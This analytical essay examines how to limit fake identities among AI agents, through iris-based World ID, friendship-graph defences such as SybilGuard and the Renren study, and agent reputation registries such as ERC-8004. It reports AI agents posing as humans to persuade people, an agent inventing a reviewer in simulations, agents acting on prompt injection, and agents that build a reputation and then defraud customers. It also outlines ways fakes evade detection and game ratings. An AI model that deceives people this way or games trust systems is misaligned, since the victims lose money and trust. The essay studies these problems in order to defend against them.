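The paper doesn't assess whether World ID meets the requirements, and it says it endorses no particular system. Several of its authors worked at OpenAI, and an employee of World's developer, Tools for Humanity, contributed ideas. These ties are a reason to look carefully at how well such credentials work in practice, though the paper also discusses the credentials' risks at length.

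Adler and colleagues would like several issuers, so that no single one has too much power. However, this loosens the limit on accounts per person. If a forum accepts credentials from five issuers, one person could open five accounts. That is much better than a thousand, but five accounts could swing a vote among a dozen people.

### AgentKit

In 2026 World released a test version of AgentKit, which lets an agent show that a verified human stands behind it. Browserbase, a company that rents out web browsers for agents to use, describes the steps:

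1. A person who has passed the Orb's check registers a cryptocurrency wallet for the agent in AgentBook, a public registry on World's blockchain.
2. When the agent visits a site, it signs a message with the wallet's key. The message includes the site's address and expires soon afterwards.
3. The site checks the signature and expiry time, then looks up the wallet in AgentBook.

The site can then set limits per human rather than per agent. According to Exa's *What is AgentKit?*, the search company gives each verified human 100 free requests a month, shared among all of that person's agents. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit* reports a demonstration in which agents bought 500 hats for their owners, with a limit of one per human regardless of how many agents an owner created.

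These are sensible uses, because a person who cheats gains only a few searches or a hat, but they also reduce privacy. To share one allowance among Maria's agents, Exa has to know that their wallets belong to the same person, though not who she is. If one of her agents uses the same wallet on two sites, both sites see the same address and can compare records, which World ID's separate codes were meant to prevent.

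According to Adler and colleagues, World announced 6 million sign-ups in July 2024, making it by far the largest project of its kind they listed. Proof of Humanity, a rival, had about 17,000 members in 2022. By April 2026, Zoom and DocuSign were adding World ID to their products, but Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that World had struggled to persuade ordinary internet users to sign up. A forum that required World ID today would exclude most of its potential members.

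### Buying and borrowing people

An agent that can pay someone for their credential doesn't need to forge one. In May 2023, news outlets reported that people in China were buying World IDs from people who had enrolled in other countries. World acknowledged that some people had enrolled for money and that their credentials had gone to a third party's app.

Adler and colleagues also expect *authentication farms*, where people verify accounts and hand them over to AI users. Businesses that sell CAPTCHA solutions already work much like this. Strict limits per person help because each worker can then supply only a few accounts to any one site.

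A market in credentials brings back the pricing problem from Moltbook. Suppose renting a credential costs $50. An attacker who wants to outvote three honest reviewers needs four credentials, which cost $200. That is very little if a successful vote is worth $10,000. Proof of personhood is still stronger than an ordinary fee because honest participants don't have to pay the $50. An attacker also needs a new person for each extra vote, and the supply of willing people is limited.

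World's main technical defence against someone using another person's credential is a face check, in which the user takes a selfie and the phone compares it with a picture taken at enrolment. The check makes this harder when the owner is absent, but it doesn't help much if the owner is paid or forced to take selfies. An Orb can check that an eye is real, but not whether the person wanted to enrol or who will control the account afterwards.

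Making credentials easy to recover also discourages sales, because a buyer won't pay much for something the seller can take back. But if recovery gives the seller a new credential, the seller can use it to escape every ban on the old one. World ID 4.0 avoids this problem by keeping the same codes after a key change.

### Errors and exclusion

The iris check can miss a match, which lets one person get two credentials, or find a false match, which stops an honest newcomer from enrolling. Raising the threshold for *d* catches more duplicates but also turns away more honest people.

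False matches become more common as the database grows, because the system compares each newcomer with everyone already in it. Suppose the chance of a false match with any one person is *p*, and the errors are independent. With *N* people enrolled, the chance that a newcomer matches somebody by mistake is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If *p* is one in a billion, this is about 1% with 10 million people enrolled and 63% with a billion. These figures are illustrative, not World's measured error rate, but they show why a check that works well in one country may not work worldwide.

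Some people can't use the system because an Orb can't read their irises or there is no Orb nearby. World argues that biometrics are more inclusive than the alternatives because they don't require legal documents. This is a fair point, since Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that 850 million people have no official identification. But a hostile government could keep Orbs out of the country, or deny its own credentials to dissidents.

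Even an optional credential can put pressure on people who don't have one. Adler and colleagues expect honest owners to verify their agents, and sites to become suspicious of unverified agents as a result. That may help against fraud, but sites couldn't tell a fraudster from someone who simply doesn't want an iris scan.

### Trusting the issuer

The zero-knowledge proof shows that Maria's secret is on World's list, but not that everybody on the list is human. A dishonest issuer could add a million invented people, and their proofs would be as valid as hers. World ID therefore still depends on the kind of trusted authority Douceur described, in this case one that checks people with a camera.

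World ID also depends on the Orb, the camera that scans people's eyes. Each Orb signs its output so that World can tell a real scan from a forged one. TEE.fail extracted keys from server chips, and someone who extracted an Orb's signing key might be able to enrol eyes that don't exist. World could stop accepting scans from that Orb once it noticed, but it would also have to work out which of the Orb's earlier enrolments were genuine.

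World vouches for its users, but it has also offered many of them its cryptocurrency. Adler and colleagues warn that such tokens complicate an issuer's incentives. Regulators have objected to the effect of these offers on consent. Kenya suspended the project in August 2023, and in May 2025 its High Court ordered World to delete Kenyans' biometric data, partly because the offer of cryptocurrency had induced people to consent. In January 2025, Brazil's data protection authority banned payments for iris scans for a similar reason. Spain's data protection authority had ordered World to stop collecting data in March 2024, after complaints about issues including the enrolment of minors.

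World usually replies that it keeps very little data. In The Block's *Sam Altman’s Worldcoin unveils World ID protocol and SDK*, Sada, an executive, says the Orb destroys the images and sends out only the iris code, unless the user chooses to have the images stored. *Some rough impressions of Worldcoin* (2023), a post on a cryptography blog, calls it odd that the company offered this choice if it had no plans for the data. World later dropped that form of storage.

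The harder dispute is about the codes. In December 2024, Bavaria's data protection authority, which supervises World under EU law, ordered it to give people a proper way to have their data deleted. World appealed, arguing that its technology makes the data anonymous.

Privacy conflicts with the one-per-person rule. If World deletes every trace of Maria's irises, she can enrol again as a new person, with new codes and no bans. To prevent that, World has to keep enough data to recognise her, so it can't truthfully tell her that it has deleted everything. An issuer could compromise by keeping codes for a fixed period after someone leaves, but that would only delay the second enrolment.

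### A verified human with a disobedient agent

Suppose a site allows three agents per verified human. An operator who wants to run a thousand agents on it needs 334 people to cooperate, which makes it much harder to fabricate a crowd. But the limit doesn't show whether any of those agents is doing what its human wants.

AgentKit shows that a verified person registered the agent's wallet, but not whether they wanted a particular purchase. An agent misled by prompt injection still has the wallet's key and can produce a valid signature. Browserbase checks the signature only when a browser session begins, and the session stays verified until it ends. Checking every request would catch an agent whose registration had lapsed, but not one that had started following someone else's instructions.

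The credential gives owners a reason to supervise their agents. Adler and colleagues suggest that if an owner doesn't deal with harm their agent causes, the site could suspend the owner's right to verify agents. The owner couldn't escape the suspension by starting a new agent. Suspension works best against repeated nuisances, because it comes after the harm, and a victim who wanted to sue would still need to learn the owner's name.

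### Why agents can't have personhood of their own

Giving each agent its own proof of uniqueness, without involving a human, would be unreliable. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* argues that identity checks anchored in biology don't fit agents, which have no body and can be copied. World's iris check works because people can't be copied. The closest thing an agent has to an iris is a fingerprint of its program, but checking that would make a thousand customers running the same product look like one agent, and would let one operator pass off a thousand slightly altered copies as different agents.

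*Toward Web 4.0* lists the lack of a Sybil-resistant identity for agents as a gap in current standards and research. Its formal model includes a uniqueness rule for agents *a*ᵢ and *a*ⱼ:

*a*ᵢ ≠ *a*ⱼ ⟹ idᵢ ≠ idⱼ.

In words, two different agents must have different identifiers. A registry can enforce this easily by refusing to issue the same identifier twice. Stopping a Sybil attack requires something closer to the reverse:

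idᵢ ≠ idⱼ ⟹ ownerᵢ ≠ ownerⱼ.

This requires two identifiers to have two different owners, which nothing in the agents' software can establish. AgentKit partly solves the problem by linking agents to a person whom World ID has verified with an iris scan. One person can still have many agents, but a site can count them all as one.

That is usually the right thing to count in a vote, although two people who send copies of the same agent may still contribute only one independent opinion. This count is less useful when a group wants to limit the influence of AI. *Toward Web 4.0* proposes that AI agents should hold no more than a set fraction of the votes in an online organisation, and finds that no blockchain-based organisation enforces such a limit. World ID couldn't enforce one alone, because a person can verify an account and then let an agent run it. Adler and colleagues suggest that sites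 look for signs that an agent is running an account, such as activity at all hours, though a capable agent could easily learn to limit its activity to normal hours.

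## Renren and friendship networks as a defence

World ID counts people by scanning their eyes, which requires an issuer that everyone trusts. Friendships might serve the same purpose without such an issuer, because someone who opens a thousand accounts in an afternoon still can't make a thousand real friends. Computer scientists built defences on this idea in the 2000s. But in 2011, researchers studied Renren, then China's largest social network, and found that its fake accounts had befriended many real users.

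### Few links between two regions

A social network can be drawn with a dot for each account and a line between any two friends. Honest people's accounts form one region and an attacker's fakes form another. The attacker can add any number of lines among the fakes, but a line from a fake to an honest person needs that person's consent. Researchers call such a line an *attack edge*.

If an attacker creates a million fakes but has only ten attack edges (links between fakes and real users), the fakes form a huge region connected to the rest of the network by only ten links. *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) gives participants a way to exploit that structure without anyone seeing the whole network. Links among fakes don't help the attacker here, whereas in Douceur's model accepted fakes could vouch for more fakes.

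A link in SybilGuard represents strong trust between two people, such as relatives or colleagues. The two agree on a secret key outside the system, for instance by phone. If Mallory befriends Alice and then invents a thousand accounts, the accounts all have to reach Alice with Mallory's one key, so Alice's computer treats them as a single link.

### The random-walk test

A *random walk* goes from a person to a randomly chosen friend, then to a random friend of that friend, and so on. SybilGuard makes these choices in advance. Each computer makes a fixed table that pairs every incoming link with a different outgoing one. For example, Carol's computer might pass anything from Alice to Dan, anything from Dan to Ben, and anything from Ben to Alice.

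Suppose Alice wants to decide whether to accept a stranger called Eve:

1. Eve's computer sends her public key out along each of her links. Other computers forward it according to their tables until it has travelled *w* steps.
2. Every computer on the route records the key and the step at which it arrived. Eve's computer learns who was on the route.
3. Alice's computer has done the same for her own routes.
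4. Eve sends Alice her lists, and Alice looks for people who appear on both her routes and Eve's.
5. Alice asks each of these people, who must sign their replies, whether they have Eve's key on record.
6. If at least half of Alice's routes have a confirmed meeting point with one of Eve's, Alice accepts her.

Honest people's routes usually meet, for the same reason that a group of 23 people probably includes two with the same birthday. SybilGuard used routes of about 2,000 steps in a network of a million people. If each step landed on a random person, two such routes would miss each other only about 2% of the time, since (1 − 0.002)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018.

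A fake's route has to cross an attack edge before it can meet Alice's. Because the tables are fixed, all routes that cross the same attack edge follow the same path from there. They differ only in how many steps they have already taken, and each computer on the path keeps one key per step number. Alice therefore accepts at most *w* fakes per attack edge, even if the attacker has millions.

Alice's own route could also enter the fake region, where the attacker controls it. With *g* attack edges and *n* honest people, the chance of this is at most *gw*/*n* for an average honest person. For 50 attack edges in the million-person network, the limit is 10%. Requiring half of Alice's routes to agree protects her if only a few enter that region.

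### SybilLimit

Two thousand fakes per link is a weak limit, since an attacker with 500 links could match a million honest people. *SybilLimit* (Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, 2008) replaced the long routes with many short ones and used only the last link of each. A stranger passes if one of their last links is also one of Alice's and their key is on record there. Alice also counts how many strangers she has accepted through each of her last links and rejects anyone who would push a count far above the average. This limits the damage from routes that stray.

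| | SybilGuard | SybilLimit |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in fakes accepted per attack edge | √*n* log *n* | log *n* |
| Fakes accepted per attack edge, with a million honest people | about 2,000 | about 10 |
| Attack edges the limit can withstand | about 15,000 | about 100,000 |
| Attack edges needed for fakes to outnumber honest people | about 500 | nearly 100,000 |

Yu and colleagues also proved that no method of this kind can reduce the number of fakes per attack edge to near zero. These methods are therefore suited to limiting large numbers of fakes. Like a fee, they would not have kept out the one reviewer that the AISI agent invented.

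### What has to be true

*A Survey on Privacy and Security in Online Social Networks* (2015) lists three assumptions behind most such defences. Attack edges must be few. The honest region must be *fast mixing*, meaning that a short random walk from anywhere in it could end almost anywhere else in it. The defender must also know at least one honest account, because the map shows two regions joined by a few lines but doesn't show which region is fake. In SybilGuard, the known honest account is Alice's own.

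A company that can see the whole friendship network doesn't need the exchange of keys. SybilRank, a later method that the survey describes, calculates how likely a short walk from a known honest account is to end at each other account, then adjusts for how many friends that account has. Accounts with low scores are probably fake. SybilRank is simpler to run, but it relies on the same assumptions.

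### The fakes on Renren

Renren had 120 million users and worked much like Facebook. Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2011), in *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, had access to the company's internal records. They first compared the behaviour of 1,000 fake and 1,000 real accounts, which volunteers had checked by hand. The fake accounts sent friend requests much faster. People accepted 26% of the fake accounts' requests, compared with 79% of real users'. Real users' friends were also far more likely to be friends with each other than the fake accounts' friends were.

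A simple detector based on these three signs caught 98.7% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the real users. Renren began using it in August 2010 and had banned about 100,000 accounts with its help by February 2011. Older methods had caught another 560,000, so the researchers could map the friendships of about 660,000 fakes.

Most of these fake accounts were not friends with any other fake account. The paper gives the share as over 70% in one place and 80% in another. The largest connected group contained 63,541 fakes, which had 134,941 links among themselves and 73 times as many (9,848,881) to real users. Every other group also had more links to real users than among its own members.

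Even the links among fakes seem to have been accidental, because most formed at random points in the accounts' lives. Attackers used software that looked for popular users to befriend. It sometimes picked fakes that had become popular, and fakes accept almost every request.

SybilLimit limits how many fakes it accepts per attack edge (a link between a fake and a real user), which helps only if many fakes have to share each edge. The fakes in the largest group had an average of 155 attack edges each. At ten fakes per edge, SybilLimit could accept about 98 million fakes through these links, on a network of 120 million users. A random walk that started at one of these fakes would usually reach a real user on its first step.

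The detector may have exaggerated the pattern slightly, because it looked for accounts whose friends didn't know each other and so could have missed a tightly connected group of fakes. But Renren's older methods had found most of the fakes in the study, and this bias can't explain nearly ten million links to real people.

A better defence of SybilGuard is that it was meant for links between people who trust each other in real life, not for casual online friendships. Renren's results don't contradict its mathematics, but they do show that a website can't simply run SybilGuard on its friend lists.

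### Socialbots on Facebook

In *The Socialbot Network* (2011), Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues ran 102 automated accounts on Facebook for eight weeks. People accepted 3,055 of the bots' 8,570 friend requests, or about 36%, even though they mostly used Facebook to keep up with people they already knew and might have been expected to be more careful there.

The bots first approached 5,053 random users, of whom 19.3% accepted. They then approached friends of their new friends, and the acceptance rate rose to 54.6%. Among people who had many friends in common with a bot, it reached about 80%. Some of this increase may come from the choice of targets, since people who accept strangers may have friends who do the same. Still, attack edges evidently got easier to obtain as the bots collected more of them, and the defences depend on these edges staying hard to obtain.

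Facebook blocked only 20 of the bots, all after users had reported them as spam. These were very limited bots that posted random quotations from a website and could not hold a conversation.

### How well connected real networks are

The second assumption has problems too. Yu and colleagues tested SybilLimit on data from three real networks and concluded that walks of 10 to 20 steps were enough. In *Measuring the Mixing Time of Social Graphs* (2010), Mohaisen, Yun and Kim directly measured how long a walk must be before its starting point hardly matters. For the worst starting points, it took at least 100 to 400 steps on Facebook, YouTube and a network of computer scientists who had co-written papers. On the blogging site LiveJournal, it took 1,500 to 2,500.

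Walks from most starting points mixed faster than those from the worst, but usually still more slowly than SybilLimit assumed. The earlier tests had also removed people with few links, which shortens the walks needed. When Mohaisen and colleagues did this to the computer scientists' network, walks mixed much faster, but the network lost about three-quarters of its people. Keeping everyone requires longer routes, which are more likely to stray and let in more fakes.

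*SybilFrame* (2015) attributes the slow mixing to the many small communities people form around places, schools and jobs. A random walk can stay inside one of these for a long time, and a small town with few links to the rest of the network looks a bit like a region of fake accounts.

Mohaisen and colleagues also noticed that networks based on real acquaintance, such as those linking physicists who write papers together, tended to mix more slowly than looser online networks. So random walks often work worst on the networks where attack edges should be hardest to get.

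### When an agent can talk to everyone

The attackers on Renren got their friend links without much conversation. Winning someone's trust used to take a person weeks, which limited how many people one attacker could befriend, but an agent can hold thousands of conversations at once.

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) had 22 people exchange messages for a week with two partners, a human and an AI agent posing as one. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded 46% of the time and the humans 18%, and participants reported trusting the AI more.

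The study was small, the two partners recommended different apps, and the human partners had only six hours of training. The researchers also assigned the partners, so the result doesn't show how readily people accept a stranger. But it suggests that once a conversation has begun, an agent can build the kind of trust that SybilGuard relies on. The study used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are now old models.

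Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers covertly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The forum's users had not volunteered, and the researchers told its moderators only afterwards. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 comments from 33 of the accounts. In 43% of the comments, the AI claimed an identity of its own, such as a profession or a personal history. Forum members award a mark when someone changes their view, and public reports credited each account with 6 to 12 marks. That is a respectable record for accounts that averaged about 46 comments each, but it measures persuasion rather than the ability to make friends.

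Simple gestures seem to have less effect. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave Reddit users small awards with a friendly note, either from an account that looked human or from one labelled as a bot. The awards didn't make people more active. More people wrote back to the human-looking account than to the labelled one, which is encouraging for rules that require bots to identify themselves but also gives dishonest operators a reason to leave the label off.

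An agent could also avoid the signs that exposed Renren's fake accounts by sending only a few requests a week, only to people it had already talked to, and staying within one circle so that its friends knew each other. Platforms may still find other signs, but online friendship no longer seems scarce enough to limit fakes. Meeting in person remains much harder to fake. SybilGuard suggests phone calls for exchanging keys, but a call is weaker evidence now that agents can speak.

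An attacker can also get links by taking over an honest person's account. Yu and colleagues suggested capping each person at about 30 friends so that one stolen account would give the attacker only 30 attack edges. Those edges would still be enough for about 60,000 fakes under SybilGuard or 300 under SybilLimit. If people let their agents answer friend requests, an attacker may only have to mislead the agent.

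### Links that cost something

A defence could count only links that are expensive to create, such as business contracts. If an attack edge costs *c* and gets *f* fakes accepted, each fake costs the attacker *c*/*f*. At $100 per edge, a fake costs 5 cents under SybilGuard and $10 under SybilLimit. Creating enough fakes to match a million honest participants would cost about $50,000 under SybilGuard and $10 million under SybilLimit.

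A $100 fee per account would make each fake account more expensive, but honest users would have to pay it too. Companies already have contracts with suppliers and customers, so they could use these links at little extra cost. This seems to be the main advantage of costly links, although the argument rests on arithmetic rather than an experiment.

The cost of earning a link depends on the type of contract. An attacker who has to deliver steel for six months faces a real expense. If the contract is for translation or computer code, an agent may be able to do the work cheaply and profit while it collects attack edges.

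Another option is to have Alice deposit money, say $100, when she vouches for someone, and lose it if that person turns out to be fake. This would make her more careful but no better at spotting a fake. The victims of the romance scams that Gressel and colleagues investigated had their own savings at stake, yet they often lost tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars to someone they had come to trust.

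Links that take more effort to form would also be fewer, so honest newcomers would find it harder to pass a random-walk test. An established group of trading companies might accept that and check the occasional newcomer by hand. On a forum like Moltbook, where most members have no contracts with each other, the test would reject almost everyone.

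## ERC-8004 and reputation scores

Agents with no acquaintances or contracts in common can still judge each other by past work, as buyers do with a seller's ratings. A *reputation system* collects reports of participants' conduct and turns them into scores. In January 2026, developers launched one for AI agents on the Ethereum blockchain, and versions on two other blockchains soon followed. By mid-May, the three held about 155,000 ratings, roughly nine in ten of them from reviewers whom researchers flagged as possibly coordinated.

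### Three registries

The system follows a standard, *ERC-8004*, which De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) first drafted in August 2025. It has three parts:

- The **identity registry** gives each agent a number and a link to a file with its name, description and contact points. The number is a token that the owner can sell.
- The **reputation registry** stores feedback from customers, who may be people or other agents.
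- The **validation registry** is for independent checks of an agent's work, for example by someone who runs the same job again.

In the first draft, an agent that accepted a task also authorised the customer to leave feedback. The draft lists this as a security measure and doesn't mention Sybil attacks. A later version, Ethereum's *ERC 8004*, warns that authorisation only partly prevents spam, because Sybil attacks can still inflate the reputation of fake agents. An agent can authorise fake customers that it controls. The developers expected other people to build systems that score the reviewers.

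The software now running is more open than either version. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that any account can rate an agent except those of its owner and authorised operators. An owner can get around this restriction by opening another account. Anyone who asks the registry for an agent's average score has to name the reviewers to include, but an agent dealing with another for the first time will often have no list of reviewers it trusts.

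### What the ratings contained

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as possibly coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
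| Rated agents left with no ratings once flagged reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The researchers flagged reviewers whose accounts got their first money from the same source. This doesn't prove that one party controlled them, since a company might fund accounts for many separate customers. But the largest groups also reviewed long lists of agents, giving the same few scores with the same labels, which looks more like automated posting than genuine feedback.

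At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain had neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent anyone the kind of payment that agents usually accept.

The scores are hard to interpret even when the reviewers are honest. The registry accepts almost any number, and people have used it for marks out of 5, marks out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars. A single rating can therefore wreck an average. If an agent has *n* ratings with mean *m*, an attacker can move the mean to *τ* with one rating of

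(*n* + 1)*τ* − *nm*.

For an agent with ten ratings averaging 60, one rating of 390 raises the mean to 90. If ratings were capped at 100, an attacker would need to post 30 perfect scores to get the same result, which would cost about eight cents on Base. Most agents have so few ratings that one perfect score is enough.

Xiong and colleagues recommend using medians, limiting each reviewer's influence and tying ratings to payments. These changes would help, but an operator can still pay its own agent and then rate it. The operator gets the money back minus any fees, so the fake rating costs only about that much.

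Honest agents have hardly begun to rate each other. OB-David found in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* that about 95% of agents on Ethereum had no feedback by 9 June, and that little of the feedback on the others came from agents. Some dealings between agents may leave no public record.

### EigenTrust

Computer scientists worked on the problem of fake ratings long before ERC-8004, because users of file-sharing networks kept downloading fake files. In *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (2003), Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina gave more weight to ratings from peers who had good reputations themselves.

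Each peer *i* counts its good downloads from peer *j* and subtracts the bad ones to get *s*ᵢⱼ. It then normalises the result:

*c*ᵢⱼ = max(*s*ᵢⱼ, 0) / Σₖ max(*s*ᵢₖ, 0).

A peer's ratings of others now add up to 1, so it can't gain influence by reporting a million good downloads. The algorithm then updates every peer's score *t* repeatedly until the scores settle:

new *t*ⱼ = (1 − *a*) Σᵢ *c*ᵢⱼ*t*ᵢ + *a* *p*ⱼ.

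The sum passes each peer's score on to the peers it rated well. The last term gives a fraction *a* of the total to a few *pre-trusted peers*, such as the network's first members. They share *p* equally, and everyone else's *p* is zero. If a peer has rated no one positively, its score also goes to the pre-trusted peers.

Suppose A is pre-trusted and has had eight good downloads from B and two from C. B has rated only A. C is dishonest and has rated nobody. If *a* = 0.2 and A starts with the whole score, the first update leaves A with 0.2, B with 0.64 and C with 0.16. The table shows where the scores settle, and what happens if C invents a fourth peer, D, and C and D rate only each other.

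| Peer | C alone | C with the fake D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| D | – | 0.15 |

The fake doubles C's score, and together the pair hold a third of the total. If C invents a thousand more peers that rate only one another, the group still holds a third, because its total depends on how much score A passes to C. Without the pre-trusted term, C and D would end up with the entire score, because A would lose some to C in every round and they would never pass any back.

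In the EigenTrust simulations, fake files fell to around 10% of all downloads, even when up to 70% of peers were malicious and whether or not they rated each other highly. Malicious peers that supplied real files half the time raised the share of fake downloads to 28%. The method also needs every pre-trusted peer to be honest.

### Why equal treatment fails

In *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (2005), Cheng and Friedman proved that a reputation system can't resist Sybil attacks if it treats all participants alike, meaning that scores depend only on the pattern of ratings and not on participants' names.

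The proof starts with a network of a hundred honest agents, one of which has the best score. An attacker creates a hundred fakes and makes them rate each other in exactly the same pattern. Because the two networks have identical ratings, a rule that treats all agents alike must give the best fake the same score as the best honest agent, even though no honest agent has ever rated any of the fakes.

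A trusted starting point distinguishes the real network from a copy made of fake agents, because only the real network contains it. If scores flow outward from that point along ratings, and no agent in the real network has rated one in the copy, the fake agents receive no score.

Cheng and Friedman showed that some rules of this kind go further and stop an agent from raising its own score, however many fakes it creates. One such rule, *maximum flow*, treats each rating as a pipe of limited width and an agent's score as the amount of water that can reach it from the starting point. An attacker can add any number of pipes behind itself, but all the water still has to arrive through pipes that other agents provided. EigenTrust doesn't meet this stricter standard, as C's doubled score shows.

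The theorem applies to an ERC-8004 average taken over all reviewers, because that average has no trusted starting point. Counting only chosen reviewers provides one, much as SybilGuard starts from Alice's own account. However, someone has to choose the reviewers well, and an honest newcomer looks the same as a fake if no trusted reviewer has dealt with them.

### Starting again under a new name

An agent can also escape a bad score by dropping the name attached to it. Friedman and Resnick studied this in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), using a game in which players repeatedly meet new partners, decide whether to cooperate, and can leave and return under a new name.

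If people treat strangers as well as they treat those with good records, a cheat loses nothing by starting again under a new identity. Friedman and Resnick proved that newcomers therefore have to accept some disadvantage, such as worse treatment until they build a good record, and that no other arrangement can produce much more cooperation.

Suppose an agent can take a $500 advance payment and disappear. If a new agent has to do its first 20 jobs at $30 below the usual price, starting again costs $600, which is more than the agent stole. But every honest newcomer loses the same $600. Friedman and Resnick suggested avoiding this by limiting each person to one pseudonym per community, without revealing who they are. World ID does much the same by giving each person a separate code for each service.

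Registering a new name on ERC-8004 costs little more than the blockchain's fee. A dishonest operator may not even need a new name to escape a bad score, because each blockchain keeps its own records. In *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a developer describes having one agent on three blockchains, with three separate scores and nothing on any of them to prove that it's the same agent. The separate records are therefore a nuisance for honest developers too.

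### AgentRank-UC

Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, propose a ranking called AgentRank-UC that tries to separate popularity from quality. It runs two calculations similar to EigenTrust's. One gives a usage score *x*, based on which agents call on which others. The other gives a competence score *y*, based on how well those calls went. An agent's final score is proportional to

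*x*^*p* · *y*^(1−*p*),

where *p* sets the balance between the two. Agents that call each other all day can push up *x*, but this shouldn't improve *y* if their work is poor.

To test this, Krishanamachari and Rajesh simulated a marketplace with a colluding group of 5 to 10 mediocre agents that mostly called one another. These are the averages over three types of task:

| Ranking method | Colluders' share of the total score | True competence of the ten top-ranked honest agents |
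|---|---|---|
| Usage only | 16% | 0.80 |
| AgentRank-UC | 12% | 0.83 |
| Competence only | 8% | 0.84 |
| Plain success rate | 7% | 0.88 |

AgentRank-UC outperformed a ranking based on usage counts, but a ranking that ignored usage did better than both. Krishanamachari and Rajesh point out that success rates are unrealistically reliable in their simulation, where data is plentiful and each agent performs equally well for every caller.

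The larger problem is that the simulated colluders reported each other's work honestly. The program drew each result from the agent's real ability, so a colluder's poor work was recorded as poor. Real colluders would report perfect results. Krishanamachari and Rajesh name this as a threat and propose signed reports, confirmations from the agent that did the work, and random audits of 1% to 5% of the records. They didn't test any of these against lying colluders. If one operator controls both sides of an invented job, their signatures will be valid and their counts will match.

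The ranking also gives every agent a minimum score so that newcomers stay visible. In most of the experiments, this baseline was the same for everyone. An operator who added 900 fakes to a marketplace with 100 honest agents would then receive 90% of the total baseline score, which is the kind of equal treatment Cheng and Friedman warned about. The proposal allows a marketplace to give verified agents a larger baseline or let new agents gain influence slowly. But both measures disadvantage honest newcomers, which Friedman and Resnick's result implies is unavoidable.

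### Endorsements from several fields

The MolTrust system has been running since March 2026. In *Trust Without Trusting*, Kroehl (2026), who works for the company behind it, says the system heavily penalizes agents whose endorsements come from fewer than three fields, such as commerce, travel and music. Only the system's initial agents are exempt. The penalty is meant to force fraudsters to keep up a believable presence in several unrelated markets.

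MolTrust also looks for agents with nearly the same endorsers. It divides the number of endorsers two agents share by the number of different endorsers they have between them, and treats a score of 0.8 or more as suspicious. Two agents that have ten endorsers between them and share eight would score 0.8. An operator with many fake agents could stay below the threshold by varying which agents endorse which.

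Requiring three fields would hinder a human fraudster who knows only one business, but it would be less of an obstacle for an AI agent that can book a hotel, write a product description and tag a music file in the same minute. It may also permanently exclude an honest agent that only translates contracts.

When an attacker wants an endorsement from somebody else's agent, requiring signatures from both sides of a transaction forces the attacker to steal keys, as Kroehl argues. But an operator who runs both agents already has both keys. MolTrust also links violations to an agent's owner, so switching agents doesn't erase them. This is a good defense against easily created pseudonyms if owners can't easily get new identities too.

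The system had only dozens of agents and endorsements when Kroehl wrote. He says its thresholds are rules of thumb that nobody has tested under attack.

### When the past is a poor guide

Even honest ratings describe only what an agent has done so far, and an agent can change more suddenly than people usually do. The owner of an ERC-8004 identity can also sell it, and because the ratings stay attached to the agent's number, the buyer gets a record earned under the previous owner.

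The model behind an agent's name can also change. In the forum discussion of *ERC-8004*, a developer objected that an agent's signature doesn't cover the language model it uses, although models can behave very differently. For example, an operator could switch an agent from Mythos 5.1 to Mythos 5 without affecting its score, even though Mythos 5 attacked far more often in AISI's simulated challenges. Hardware attestation can reveal some of these changes, but if every update reset an agent's score, honest agents would repeatedly have to start over as newcomers.

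An agent can also behave well on purpose until it has something worth stealing. Suppose it makes $5 profit on each job and expects a hundred more jobs. Its reputation is worth about $500, which may be enough to keep it honest with a customer's $50 but not with $10,000. Human sellers face the same temptation, but they need months to earn good ratings. An operator can have forty agents do thousands of small jobs at once, then use each agent's reputation for one large theft.

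Ranking systems often give recent behaviour more weight so that scores reflect changes sooner. AgentRank-UC halves the weight of old results at regular intervals, and Krishanamachari and Rajesh suggest an interval of one to seven days. In their simulation, shorter intervals demoted an agent faster after its work got worse. But with a one-day interval, a fraud from a week ago counts for less than 1% as much as a fraud today, so an agent could escape a bad record by waiting. A marketplace should probably let ordinary mistakes fade and keep proven fraud on record for much longer.

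Ratings are more useful for predicting the quality of routine work. If an agent has translated a thousand contracts well for unrelated customers, it will probably translate the next one well too. The customers' later checks are good evidence of its skill, but little evidence of what it would do with a bank account password.

### Escrow and deposits

Customers can rely less on predictions if cheating costs the agent money. With *escrow*, a third party or a program holds the customer's payment until the work is done. Xiong and colleagues describe an escrow contract on Base. The customer opens a job and pays into the contract, the agent does the work, and an evaluator may check it. The contract then pays the agent, minus fees, or refunds the customer if the job fails or runs out of time. Of the 669 ratings on Base that cited a payment of the usual kind, 668 pointed to this contract.

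Escrow makes it harder for an agent to take the money and disappear, whatever name it uses. But someone still has to be trusted to decide whether the work was good enough. If the agent can choose the evaluator, it can choose a fake agent it controls. If the customer decides alone, a dishonest customer can keep the work and ask for the money back.

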